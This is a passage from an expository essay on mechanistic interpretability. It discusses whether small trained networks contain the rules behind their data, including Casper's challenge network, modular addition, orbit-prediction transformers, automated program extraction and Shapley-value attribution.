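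Heimersheim and Hobbhahn first replaced each head's attention weights with their average over all pairs, so attention no longer depended on the input. The simplified network still agreed with the full one on 92.9% of pairs and gave the correct label on 92.7%. They took this as a sign that attention did little of interest and concentrated on the simplified version.

Fixing the attention makes the mathematics much easier. The network's state at the marker's position, a list of 128 numbers, becomes a constant plus a contribution from x plus a contribution from y. Principal component analysis showed that two directions in this 128-dimensional space, which they called α and β, nearly separate the 0s from the 1s. The state's position along each direction is a number that depends on x plus a number that depends on y. Their explanation therefore comes down to a short formula, in which the network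 outputs 1 when

a₁(x) + b₁(y) > t₁ **and** a₂(x) + b₂(y) > t₂.

Each inequality acts as a filter, and the later layer of neurons computes their AND. The functions a₁, b₁, a₂ and b₂ are lists with one entry per number, and t₁ and t₂ are fixed thresholds. The formula contains no squares, roots or remainders. It matches the simplified network on 97.9% of pairs and the full network on 91.5%. Reading α and β from the full network's own states, with attention working normally, raises the match with the full network to 97.4%.

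Heimersheim and Hobbhahn concluded that the network had mostly memorised its training data in a compressed form, since four lists of 114 numbers capture so much of its behaviour. It then filled in most of the missing pairs by interpolation, labelling each one by its resemblance to nearby examples. If they are right, the network never learned the program, so nobody can read it off the weights.

The rule itself makes this plausible. Because x has only 113 possible values, a network can store the remainder step's effect on each row without computing x^1.5. The training data include roughly half of each row, which is plenty for telling one kind of row from another. The exact places where a row switches between 0 and 1 are harder to learn. If the training data leave out (30, 21), for example, the rest of row 30 doesn't determine whether the switch comes before or after 21.

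That partly fits the network's mistakes. Casper noted that the network learned the horizontal bars well and made mistakes only near curved boundaries. But missing pairs should also cause mistakes along the straight boundary, and Casper still regarded the pattern as unexplained.

### Testing an explanation by swapping activations

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn tested both of their explanations with a method called *causal scrubbing*. Redwood Research introduced the method in *Causal Scrubbing*, which applies it to a small language model and to a network that checks whether brackets balance.

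An explanation of a network implies that some of its internal differences don't matter. If the prime detector responds only to whether a number is odd, its internal state for 9 should be interchangeable with its state for 15. A researcher can give the network 9, replace the activations with those from 15, and check whether the answer stays the same. Causal scrubbing makes random swaps like this wherever they should make no difference under the explanation, and measures how much of the network's behaviour is preserved. In the image network, 93–94% of the labels stayed the same.

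If the two-filter explanation of the transformer is right, swapping many of the activations between pairs shouldn't change the output. Activations in the other 126 directions shouldn't matter, so they can come from any other pair. Along α and β, only which side of the threshold a value falls on should matter. If a pair fails one filter, its value on the other shouldn't matter either, because the AND already gives 0.

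| Activations swapped | Simplified network | Full network |
|---|---|---|
| All directions except α and β | 91.2% | 97.1% |
| All directions except α, β and a third | 92.6% | 99.3% |
| All except α and β, plus α and β values on the same side of their thresholds | 89.1% | 94.1% |
| Everything the explanation permits | 88.8% | 94.1% |

It is unclear at first what these percentages measure. The write-up's captions describe them as accuracy against Casper's true labels, with expected maxima of 92.9% for the simplified network and 98.6% for the full one. Yet one of the full network's scores is 99.3%. Random swaps could correct a few mistakes by luck, but reaching 99.3% would require correcting half of the network's mistakes without adding any.

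The summary of the same write-up defines performance differently, as the share of labels that match those of the untouched full network. The numbers fit that definition much better. The simplified network agrees with the full network on 92.9% of pairs, exactly the stated maximum, whereas its accuracy against the true labels is 92.7%. The full network agrees with itself on 100% of pairs, so a score of 99.3% is possible. The scores therefore almost certainly measure agreement with the full network, and the 98.6% maximum is a mistake. In that case, the complete explanation lowers the full network's score by 5.9 percentage points, rather than the roughly 4 that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn report.

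The test therefore supports their account of the learned function but provides no direct evidence about Casper's program. It also covers only the path from the state at the marker to the output. They checked the earlier part separately, by confirming that pairs with the same filter value line up as predicted. The account is still too coarse to explain the network's individual mistakes, because the swaps change the labels of about 750 pairs, roughly four times as many as the network gets wrong.

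### A rival explanation

Rick Goldstein thought that the network contained a coherent algorithm. His *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* describes one that works row by row. Every row of Casper's grid follows one of six patterns: all 0s, all 1s, 0s then 1s, 1s then 0s, 0s with a block of 1s in the middle, or 1s with a block of 0s in the middle. A row's pattern and the points where it switches determine the label of every pair in that row. Row 16, for example, has 0s for y = 0 and 1, then 1s up to y = 48, then 0s again. The algorithm can therefore label (16, 40) as 1 without calculating roots or remainders.

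In Goldstein's account, the network builds these patterns from four types of neuron. One type pushes a whole row towards 1, one pushes its right-hand part towards 1, one pushes its left-hand part towards 0, and one pushes its right-hand part towards 0. He picked one neuron of each type from the 1,024 in the layer, switched off the rest, and added up the four contributions. The result matched the full network's output on 98.7% of pairs.

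Goldstein also found more structure in the attention than Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had expected. Fixing all eight heads leaves 92.9% agreement with the full network, but letting heads 2 and 4 work normally raises it to 98.9%. He suspects that these heads, mainly head 2, carry information about y to the position where the network answers. That information seems to be imprecise, since a simple classifier could recover x from the state at that position every time but y only 78% of the time. This partly answers Casper's question about the mistakes, because a network with an imprecise value for y should make mistakes near the switches, and this one makes none in rows that never switch.

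The 98.7% match shows that four neurons are enough to reproduce nearly all of the outputs, though the other 1,020 may not be idle. Goldstein had a large advantage over the original competitors because Casper had already published the program. Goldstein drew the program's three boundaries over his plots of the neurons and looked for patterns that followed them, which is much easier than recovering a hidden rule.

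In *Embedding and Transformer Synthesis*, Goldstein (2023) had already shown that a transformer can work in roughly this way, by setting the weights of one himself instead of training it. For row 40, his network stores 64.5 and subtracts it from y. The result is negative when y is at most 64 and positive when y is at least 65, which is where the row switches from 0 to 1. After he added a step he hadn't anticipated, the network reproduced Casper's rule on every pair.

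A hand-built network can give the right labels without working like the trained one. Goldstein compared the two by training a simple classifier to predict each network's output from its state just after attention. The classifier was right on 85.2% of pairs for Casper's trained network and 75.5% for Goldstein's hand-built one. Rearranging the hand-built network raised the second figure to 84.0%, but the experiments left Goldstein slightly less confident in his hypothesis.

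His account may be closer to the two-filter account than it looks. For a given x, the first filter passes any y for which b₁(y) > t₁ − a₁(x). If b₁ rises steadily with y, the filter passes every y above a cutoff set by a₁(x). Combining a filter that rises with y and one that falls gives a row like 16, with a block of 1s in the middle. Row 38 has 0s only in the middle, from 53 to 60, and two filters can produce that only if one of the lists for y dips there. The network does tend to make more mistakes in rows that switch twice.

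Goldstein argued that if his mechanism is correct and the earlier one is wrong, causal scrubbing failed to catch the error. However, a coarse explanation can survive scrubbing even when a more detailed one is also true. He later suggested a compromise, in which the network uses a coherent scheme for the row patterns and interpolates to find the switches. Nobody has run a test that cleanly separates these possibilities, and Goldstein says he can't be certain his explanation is even partly correct.

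### How much does the missing program matter?

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn worked out most of what the model was doing but did not find the original labelling program. They didn't regard this as a loss for mechanistic interpretability, because they were interested in what the model was doing and did not expect the program to help them better predict the model's behaviour.

Their own measurements count against that last claim. Casper's program predicts the network's output on 98.6% of pairs, because that is the network's accuracy. The two-filter formula predicts it on 91.5%, or 97.4% when it also uses the network's own attention. Casper's program therefore gets about 180 outputs wrong, while the formula alone gets about 1,100 wrong.

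They have a stronger case about mistakes and modifications. By definition, Casper's program gives a different label from the network's for every pair the network mislabels, so it can't predict those mistakes. It is also a poor guide to the effects of editing the network. In the two-filter account, changing the entries for x = 30 affects only row 30, as with a corrupted entry in a lookup table, whereas changing the 200 in Casper's program could move the switches in many rows.

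Casper agreed that the result wasn't a loss for the field in general, but he was thinking about *microscope AI*. Some researchers hope to learn about a subject by training a network on it and then studying the network. That works best if networks do *program induction*, meaning they find a compact procedure behind the data. If they interpolate instead, Casper argues, even an excellent mechanistic understanding may not yield useful knowledge of the subject. For example, his own program can label the pair (150, 20), but the network has no entry for 150, and neither the two-filter formula nor a list of row patterns provides one.

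For this network, Casper's argument is sound. Two careful investigations produced useful descriptions of it, but neither recovered the program from the weights. He also concludes, much more broadly, that attempts to understand realistic models thoroughly will make very limited progress. That conclusion depends heavily on the further support he cites, from theoretical work and the field's difficulties, because one small network can show only that training doesn't always produce a compact program.

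This network may also have been unusually prone to memorisation. Casper avoided an overly simple rule, trained the network on half of all possible inputs, and included a remainder step that a list of 113 entries can replace. His image network, by contrast, learned a coherent solution, and other researchers have found a compact algorithm in a small transformer trained on modular addition.

Casper's standard was also too strict if taken literally. He wanted the program as well as the labels, but even perfect labels don't determine a program. Before the step that adds 5.5, z is always a whole number, so replacing 5.5 with any other number that is at least 5 and less than 6 would leave all 12,769 labels unchanged. A solver could at best find an equivalent program, which is roughly what Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found for the images.

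A competitor might still recover parts of an equivalent program from the network's outputs, even if the weights don't contain it. The first inequality in the rule, x² < 200√y, is the same as y > x⁴/40,000, so the switch comes at y = 20.25 in row 30 and y = 64 in row 40. Someone who measured enough of the network's switches might notice the fourth power, although errors near the boundaries would make this harder. Working out the remainder step from the sequence of row patterns would be harder still.

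Later contests have set different targets. Some of Alejandro Acelas's challenges accept a labelling function and score it automatically on held-out data, so an equivalent program can win. In Bau Lab's monthly *Mech Interp Puzzles*, people instead try to find the algorithm that a small network has learned. Casper's follow-up competition, described in MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, ended in March 2024. Competitors looked for better ways to rediscover *trojans*, hidden triggers planted in a network. The organisers knew that the network had learned these triggers, whereas Heimersheim and Hobbhahn could not be sure that the network they studied had learned Casper's program.

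## When does a network contain the rule behind its data?

Casper's second network labels pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 with few mistakes, but nobody has found in its weights the program that generated the labels. Other small transformers do contain a compact rule. They were trained on pairs from the same grid to do *modular addition*, which here means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the whole procedure in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The network turns addition into rotation about a circle.

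### Adding on a clock

A twelve-hour clock works the same way, because adding hours is addition modulo 12. Five hours after nine o'clock, it is two o'clock. Each hour is worth 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The network stores the cosine and sine of each number's angle and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

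For 270° and 150°, the first gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, the position of 2 on the dial. The network never has to divide by 12, because a full turn around the circle leads back to the same position.

The network scores each candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours on the clock score 0.87, and with 113 positions they would score 0.998. The network therefore repeats the calculation on several clocks that turn at different speeds and adds the scores. If each hour is worth 150° on a second clock, the right answer's total is 2, and no other candidate gets more than 1.

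*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) points out a gap in the original evidence for this account. Nanda and colleagues compared the steps of the procedure with the parts of the network one at a time. If an explanation has five steps and each fails to match the network on 2% of inputs, the whole explanation could be wrong on as many as 10%. Palumbo and colleagues therefore also test the steps in sequence, starting from the input, and report that the account of modular addition passes.

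### The same sums by another route

A network can also add correctly without using this procedure. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) showed that small changes to a network's design or starting parameters can lead it to learn a different method from the same training set. The paper calls the procedure above the Clock and the other method the Pizza.

The Pizza method averages the two positions. On the twelve-hour dial, the midpoint between 9 and 5 lies at 210°, which is half of 270° + 150°. Another pair that adds up to 2 is 1 and 1, whose midpoint lies at 30°, in the opposite direction. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. The method fails for 10 and 4 because they are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which is on every line. With 113 positions, no two numbers are exactly opposite, and a pair that is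 nearly opposite on one dial will be close together on a dial that turns twice as fast.

Both methods can give the right answer for every pair, so we can't tell from the answers alone which one a network uses, just as we couldn't with trial division and the lookup table. The network's confidence might be a clue, since a Pizza network has a weaker signal when a midpoint is near the centre. Some networks use both methods at once.

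Researchers who study the same kind of network can still disagree about what it has learned. This happened with networks that learn to combine the elements of a *group*, a set of reversible operations in which doing one after another always amounts to an operation that is also in the set. The 120 ways of shuffling five cards are an example. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda argued that these networks extend the rotation trick. Each shuffle corresponds to a matrix (a grid of numbers), and multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing one shuffle after the other. On their account, the network picks the shuffle whose matrix best matches the product.

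Stander and colleagues reported a different algorithm in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. A *coset* here is a set of shuffles that share an effect, such as moving the first card to third place. If one shuffle moves the first card to third place and the next moves the third card to fifth place, the combination moves the first card to fifth place. Enough facts of this kind identify the combined shuffle.

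Wu and colleagues (*Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, 2024) then proposed an account that draws on both. They tested it by turning it into a mathematical proof that a network's accuracy can't fall below some level. For just under half of the networks they trained on five-card shuffles, the proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. On this evidence, theirs is the best of the three accounts, but it leaves many of the networks only partly explained.

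### Orbits without gravity

When a network learns to add, its labels are the outputs of the rule itself. Scientists often hope to do something harder and train a network on observations to find the law that explains them. In astronomy, for example, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits in the 17th century as ellipses with the Sun at one focus, which predicted their positions very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that applies far beyond orbits. The gravitational force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them.

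Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits, as Kepler did, also learns the Newtonian mechanics that explains them. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position of each body. When predicting one step ahead in new solar systems, the model had a squared error about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating each body's last position.

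They then *fine-tuned* the network, meaning they trained it a little further on a new task. It had to output the gravitational force on a planet at each moment, which should be easy for a network that already works out orbits from forces. But after training on 1% of the forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly.

In a larger test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on 9,000 simulated systems and tested it on another 1,000. They then applied *symbolic regression*, a computer search for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers, to five random samples of its predictions. The search returned five different formulas, none of which resembled Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three did not include distance.

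The cosines needn't correspond to anything in the network. The search could build formulas only from sums, products, sines, cosines, exponentials and reciprocals, and it returns a formula even when no simple one fits. Better evidence comes from a comparison in which Vafa and colleagues ran the same search on predictions from a simple method with access to the true positions, velocities and masses. There, the search found Newton's law in all five samples.

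That comparison is a little unfair to the transformer, because the force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, which a network can't infer from the orbit alone. A heavier planet is pulled more strongly but is also harder to move, so its mass hardly affects its orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two known forces from each test system in the training data. They also trained a second transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, each of which moves the other, and the results were no better.

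Newton's law may not be the rule behind these data. The simulation left out the pull of the planets on each other, so every orbit is an exact ellipse. According to the paper's appendix, the program that generated the positions solved Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at a given time. For these solar systems, Newton's law and Kepler's ellipses are two programs for the same function, so no amount of orbital data could favour one over the other. The difference appears only when somebody asks about forces or adds planets heavy enough to disturb each other.

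Vafa and colleagues also tested three commercial language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each model the orbits in five systems and 10 of each system's 450 force values, without mentioning that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. We can't conclude much about current models from this, because the test was too small and the models are now too old.

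### Respecting and distinguishing states

Vafa and colleagues wanted a test that would also work outside physics. Their test uses the *state*, which is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next. In the board game Othello, the state is the arrangement of discs on the board, and different sequences of moves can lead to the same arrangement.

The researchers give every state a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on 100 labelled examples, and have it label other inputs. They repeat this with 100 different sets of labels. The network's score for *respecting state* is how often it gives the same label to two inputs in the same state, and its score for *distinguishing state* is how often it gives different labels to two inputs in different states.

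Suppose a counter starts on the first square of a line and can move right, move left or stay. The inputs "right" and "right, stay" both put it on square 2, while "right, right" and "right, right, stay" both put it on square 3. The table shows four rounds for a network that uses only the last move. Together, the rounds cover every way of labelling the two squares.

| Labels of squares 2 and 3 | right | right, stay | right, right | right, right, stay |
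|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two pairs of inputs are in the same state, which makes eight comparisons over the four rounds. The network gives matching labels in four of them, so it scores 0.5 for respecting state. The four pairs in different states make sixteen comparisons, and the labels differ in four, so it scores 0.25 for distinguishing state. A network that tracked the counter perfectly would score 1 for respecting state and 0.5 for distinguishing it, because two random labels match half the time. A network that always answered 0 would also score 1 for respecting state but 0 for distinguishing it, so the researchers need both measures. They publish rescaled scores, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

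They applied the test to five types of network that they had trained to predict the next move on a line of five squares and in Othello.

| Network | Five squares: respecting | Five squares: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 0.574 | 0.803 | 0.632 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |
| Mamba | 0.571 | 0.866 | 0.682 | 0.728 |
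| Mamba-2 | 0.617 | 0.864 | 0.653 | 0.694 |
| Transformer | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Transformer without the earlier training | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 |

For all five trained networks, the top prediction was always a legal move on the line of squares. In Othello, it was legal more than 99% of the time according to the paper's results table, though the main text gives about 90%. Even so, the networks often treated one state as two, or two states as one. The transformer did worst on the line of squares. The other four types read a sequence step by step and carry a running summary, which is a natural way to keep track of a counter.

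The training task explains some of the confusion. Squares 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same three moves, so telling them apart is of little immediate use for predicting only the next legal move. In Othello, too, the transformer scored 0.458 for distinguishing boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for boards with different ones. All five types of network showed this pattern in both games. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often put discs in the wrong places but still got the legal moves right.

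However, the two measures miss some of what a model has learned. The transformer trained to play Othello scored no better on either measure than the version without that training. Yet when the researchers fine-tuned both versions to report which player had more discs, the trained one was right 95.6% of the time and the other 75.4%. The trained transformer must have learned a good deal about the board that tests with random labels don't reveal. Vafa and colleagues do find that models with better scores tend to answer questions like this better, but the correlations range from 0.46 to 0.97.

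### A network with half of Newton built in

Three years earlier, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues had already recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a neural network in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022). They trained the network on 30 years of NASA data on the orbits of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) and found the formula by symbolic regression.

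Their network was a *graph network*, which treats the bodies as points and every pair of them as a link. For each link, a small neural network computes a vector. The design makes the vector for the reverse direction equal and opposite, as Newton's third law requires. The graph network then adds up the vectors acting on each body and divides the total by an adjustable number for that body to get its acceleration. This is Newton's second law, F = ma, so the vector must act as a force and the adjustable number as a mass. Training only had to determine how the force depends on the masses and the separation. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019) had introduced this strategy of matching parts of a network to parts of classical mechanics.

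Lemos and colleagues then took 500 outputs of the small network and searched for a formula. Their program tried over a hundred million candidates and ranked them by how much accuracy they gained for each increase in complexity. The winner was

F = −G M₁M₂ **r** / r³,

where **r** is the vector from one body to the other. Since **r** has length r, the force falls off as 1/r², as in Newton's law.

The formula predicted the orbits better than the network it came from. The masses the network learned were off by 9.1% on average, and when the researchers replaced the network with the formula and refitted the masses, the error fell to 1.6%. So the network contained only an approximation to Newton's law, and the rest came from the search, which was weighted toward simple formulas. The remaining errors were largest for bodies that hardly affect the others, such as small moons, because almost any mass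 for them would fit the data.

Lemos and colleagues say they could recover the law only because they had built in the second and third laws and spherical symmetry. They also chose convenient coordinates and gave the search the distance r as an input. The same approach can find more than its users already know, and it has produced at least one new formula. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) describes how researchers used it on a detailed simulation of dark matter and obtained a formula that predicts the concentration of dark matter from the mass of nearby structures.

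### Was it the network or the test?

Two replies to Vafa and colleagues appeared in February 2026. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the design of the transformer. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by a list of 768 numbers. These numbers started out random, so before training, the lists for two neighbouring bins were no more alike than the lists for two distant ones.

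Liu and colleagues examined the trained network with a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers that researchers fit to a chosen quantity. A probe for the coordinates reached an R² of about 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect fit, and the coordinates it recovered for a circular orbit formed a fuzzy cloud. They argue that a network that represents coordinates this poorly can't work out distances, let alone a force that depends on distance. They concede that the network might represent the coordinates in a form that a linear probe can't detect. That seems quite possible, given how precisely the network predicted positions.

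In their own simulations, Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with continuous coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues found that small errors built up from step to step until the planet crashed into the sun or flew off, and that adding random noise to the training inputs largely solved this. With the noise added, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every dataset size they tried.

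This still didn't produce Newton's law. What made the difference was the number of past positions the network could see. For a small time step Δt, a planet's next position is roughly

**r**(t + Δt) ≈ 2**r**(t) − **r**(t − Δt) + **a**(t)Δt²,

where **a** is its acceleration. A network that sees only the last two positions has to supply the acceleration itself, and that comes from the force. A network that sees a hundred positions can fit an ellipse through them and continue the curve. The probes matched this reasoning. With two positions, a probe for the force reached an R² of about 0.999, and probes for the dimensions of the ellipse reached only about 0.9. With a hundred positions, the ellipse probes reached 0.998 and the force probe about 0.9.

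The network that used more past points also made more accurate predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone choosing between the two networks by accuracy would therefore have picked the Keplerian one. Liu and colleagues suggest that the Newtonian network would perform better in unfamiliar situations, but they present this as speculation.

Their recipe also relies on the simplification that all the planets orbit a sun of the same mass, so the force depends only on position. The stars in Vafa and colleagues' simulations ranged from 0.5 to 5 times the mass of the Sun. When the mass varies like this, two positions don't determine the third, because the path of a planet at a given place and speed bends more sharply around a heavier star.

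The other reply, *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026), argues that fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to measure. Internò and colleagues repeated the orbit experiment and fitted a linear probe for the force without changing the network. On 50 test sets outside the training range, the probe's output correlated at 0.91 with the true force. The correlation was only 0.45 for a probe on the raw positions, so the network had made the force easier to decode linearly. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05.

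They attribute the damage to narrow data, because the star had the same mass in every fine-tuning example they used. This is a fair criticism of the test on our own solar system, which has only one star, but it doesn't explain the five strange formulas, which came from a network fine-tuned on 9,000 varied systems. The formula that Internò and colleagues recovered from their probe isn't quite Newton's either. It adds a 1/r² term to a leftover expression involving distance and the star's mass, whereas Newton's law is a product.

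Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to contain a rule it had not learned before the test. Internò and colleagues tested networks on simulated supernovas, which none of the networks predicted well. The frozen probes found almost no trace of the energy, with correlations of about 0.2 at best. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, evidently because the network learned the answer during the test.

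The two sides may both be right, because they mean different things by a network "having" Newton's law. A probe shows that we can read the force from the network's activations. Vafa and colleagues ask whether the network relies on the law when it learns something new, and they note that a probe can't show which of many readable quantities a network uses. An intervention would be a better test. If changing the activations that encode the force also changed the predicted orbit as Newton's law requires, that would be good evidence that the network was using the law.

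### Extracting programs automatically

All these investigations took a lot of human work, or at least a good guess about what to look for. In *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), Michaud and colleagues automated the process with MIPS, a system that turns a small recurrent network that has learned an algorithmic task into a short Python program. MIPS simplifies the network, translates its internal states into whole numbers or bits, and searches for formulas that describe how these change from one step to the next.

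MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks in the benchmark, including 13 that GPT-4, a language model from 2023, failed. GPT-4 solved 30. The approach suits tasks where the network has little to remember. For example, a program that adds two binary numbers digit by digit only needs to track whether to carry a 1, so its internal state needs only two values. It is much harder to see how to translate the internal states of a large language model into a few whole numbers.

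In 2025, Palumbo and colleagues automated one step of the analysis in a more complex case. They trained a small transformer to decide whether ten conditions on five yes/no variables, each of the form "this or that", can all be true together. Inspecting the network's attention was enough to explain its first block. For the second block, they fitted decision trees, which are chains of simple yes/no tests, to the network's behaviour. They found that the network reads the conditions and then checks the 32 possible combinations of values. A much more efficient method exists for large versions of this problem, but it isn't needed for five variables. The labels came from a standard logic solver, so here too the network learned to give the solver's answers with a program of its own.

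### What recovery depends on

A network can fit its training data long before it contains the rule. Transformers that learn modular addition often show this in an effect called *grokking*, where a network quickly gets its training examples right but does badly on new ones for a long time before suddenly improving. Nanda and colleagues found that the change inside the network is gradual. The network first memorises the examples, and at this stage it is mostly a lookup table. The rotation procedure then develops while the test scores hardly change, and finally the memorised answers fade.

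Barez and colleagues describe an explanation in which the two solutions compete. Training often includes *weight decay*, which steadily pushes parameters to be smaller and so favours whichever solution can fit the data with smaller parameters. A memorised table needs more capacity for every extra example, while the rotation procedure needs the same capacity for a thousand examples as for ten thousand. This explanation predicted that a network could lose the general rule after learning it, and experiments confirmed the prediction. It also fits the idea of a critical dataset size for grokking, which *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) traces to several earlier studies. With too few examples, memorising them takes less capacity than the rotation procedure.

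Coverage of the possible inputs matters, but it isn't enough to make a network learn the rule. Nanda and colleagues' main network found a general rule after training on 30% of the 12,769 pairs, while Casper's apparently didn't after training on half of them. The rules more likely explain the difference. Both are short as computer code, but a transformer can carry out modular addition with a few cosines and multiplications, whereas Casper's program needs square roots and an irregular remainder. A rule has to be compact in terms of the operations the network can perform easily, which may be quite different from those convenient for a programmer.

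The network's structure therefore affects which rules count as compact. A network given a hundred past positions can easily continue an ellipse, but for one given only two, computing a force is the natural solution. Lemos and colleagues went furthest in this direction by designing their network so that one learned part could only represent a force. These choices required them to know roughly what kind of law they wanted, but not the inverse-square law itself.

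Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a probe works only if the researcher already knows what to look for. They looked for forces and ellipses because Newton and Kepler had described them. If the planets had followed an unknown law, the network could have contained it and these probes would have missed it.

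## Which function does an explanation describe?

We can't judge an explanation until we know what it explains. The formula that Lemos and colleagues extracted from their graph network predicted the orbits of the solar system better than the network did. It described gravity very well but the network slightly inaccurately, because it left out the network's errors.

Watson (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Genomics*, distinguishes two targets of explanation. A *model-level explanation* concerns the trained model, whether or not the model is right. A *system-level explanation* concerns the part of nature that the model represents, and anyone who draws one from a model must assume, at least tentatively, that the model's prediction is accurate. His example is Alice, a hypothetical patient who shows few obvious signs of an aggressive type of breast cancer but whom an algorithm diagnoses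 with it. We could ask why the algorithm did so, and the answer might be that it gave a lot of weight to one gene, CXCR6. We could also ask what biological conditions led to the diagnosis. If the algorithm is mistaken, we can still explain its output, but Alice has no tumour of that type to explain.

Neither a model-level nor a system-level explanation covers what the designer wanted. Someone could know exactly how the algorithm reached its output, and everything about Alice's tumour, without knowing whether the hospital wanted to sort tumours by their biology or by the treatment they need. An explanation can therefore have three targets, which roughly match the three functions. A model-level explanation describes the learned function. A system-level explanation describes the process behind the labels, including its causes, so it covers more than the labelling function. An account of the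 designer's aim describes the intended function.

Watson suggests using model-level explanations to audit a model for bias. An audit should probably start with them, but the auditor also needs to know what the model was meant to compute. The hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted spending accurately, which was a fault only because the hospital wanted to find the sickest patients.

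### Dividing the credit for a prediction

A popular way to explain a single prediction is to divide the credit for it among the model's inputs, which researchers call *features*. *Shapley values* do this with a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Imagine that we learn the features of one case one at a time. With each new feature, our expectation of the model's output may change, and that feature gets the credit for the change. The Shapley value of feature i is its average credit over every possible order:

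φᵢ = (1/M!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over all M! orders in which we can learn them. S is the set of features we already know when we learn feature i, and v(S) is the output we expect when we know only those features.

A model can't run with some of its features missing, so we need a way to fill them in. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two methods. The *interventional* method, which Watson calls "marginal", draws the missing features from their usual range of values, regardless of the known ones. The *observational* method draws them from the values that normally accompany the known ones.

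Suppose a model takes two features, x₁ and x₂, and outputs x₁. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. When both equal 1, the output is 1. The average output is 0, so there is one unit of credit to divide between the features.

| Order in which we learn the features | Interventional credit for x₁ | Interventional credit for x₂ | Observational credit for x₁ | Observational credit for x₂ |
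|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x₂, then x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| **Average** | **1** | **0** | **0.6** | **0.4** |

The methods differ only when we learn x₂ before x₁. With a correlation of 0.8, a case with x₂ = 1 has an x₁ of 0.8 on average, so the observational method raises the expected output from 0 to 0.8 and attributes the rise to x₂. Learning x₁ then adds only 0.2. The interventional method does not use the correlation, so learning x₂ leaves the expected output at 0.

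Chen and colleagues call the interventional values "true to the model" and the observational ones "true to the data", and they argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. Someone refused a loan, for example, wants to know what would change the bank's decision. The researchers trained a model to predict defaults on peer-to-peer loans, then set each applicant's features to their averages one at a time, starting with the features that had the highest Shapley values. The predicted risk fell far more when they followed the interventional ranking.

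That result was almost inevitable, because their model was linear on the scale they used (the logarithm of the odds of default). In a linear model, the interventional value of feature i is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is the feature's weight and μᵢ is its average. Setting the feature to its average lowers the score by exactly this amount. The experiment also measured only the model's score, and an applicant who closes a bank account might improve that score without becoming more likely to repay.

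The other experiment concerned scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a *lasso*, a linear model that tends to use only a few features from each correlated group. Observational values for the lasso recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values did, because they also gave credit to genes that the lasso had left out. But interventional values did about as well for an *elastic net*, a linear model that spreads weight across correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the observational calculation took six hours.

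The phrase "true to the data" is an overstatement, because the observational formula uses the model's outputs and the correlations between the features but not the labels. If a model has learned the wrong function, the observational values describe that function, with some of the credit moved to correlated features. The observational values helped with the genes because the lasso had already learned a good deal about which ones mattered.

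Neither method reveals what the designer intended. Suppose the designer wanted the model to output x₂, but a programmer mixed up the columns. The credits are still 1 and 0 by one method and 0.6 and 0.4 by the other, just as they would be if the designer had wanted x₁. The 0.4 is half the correlation and isn't evidence that the designer planned to use x₂.

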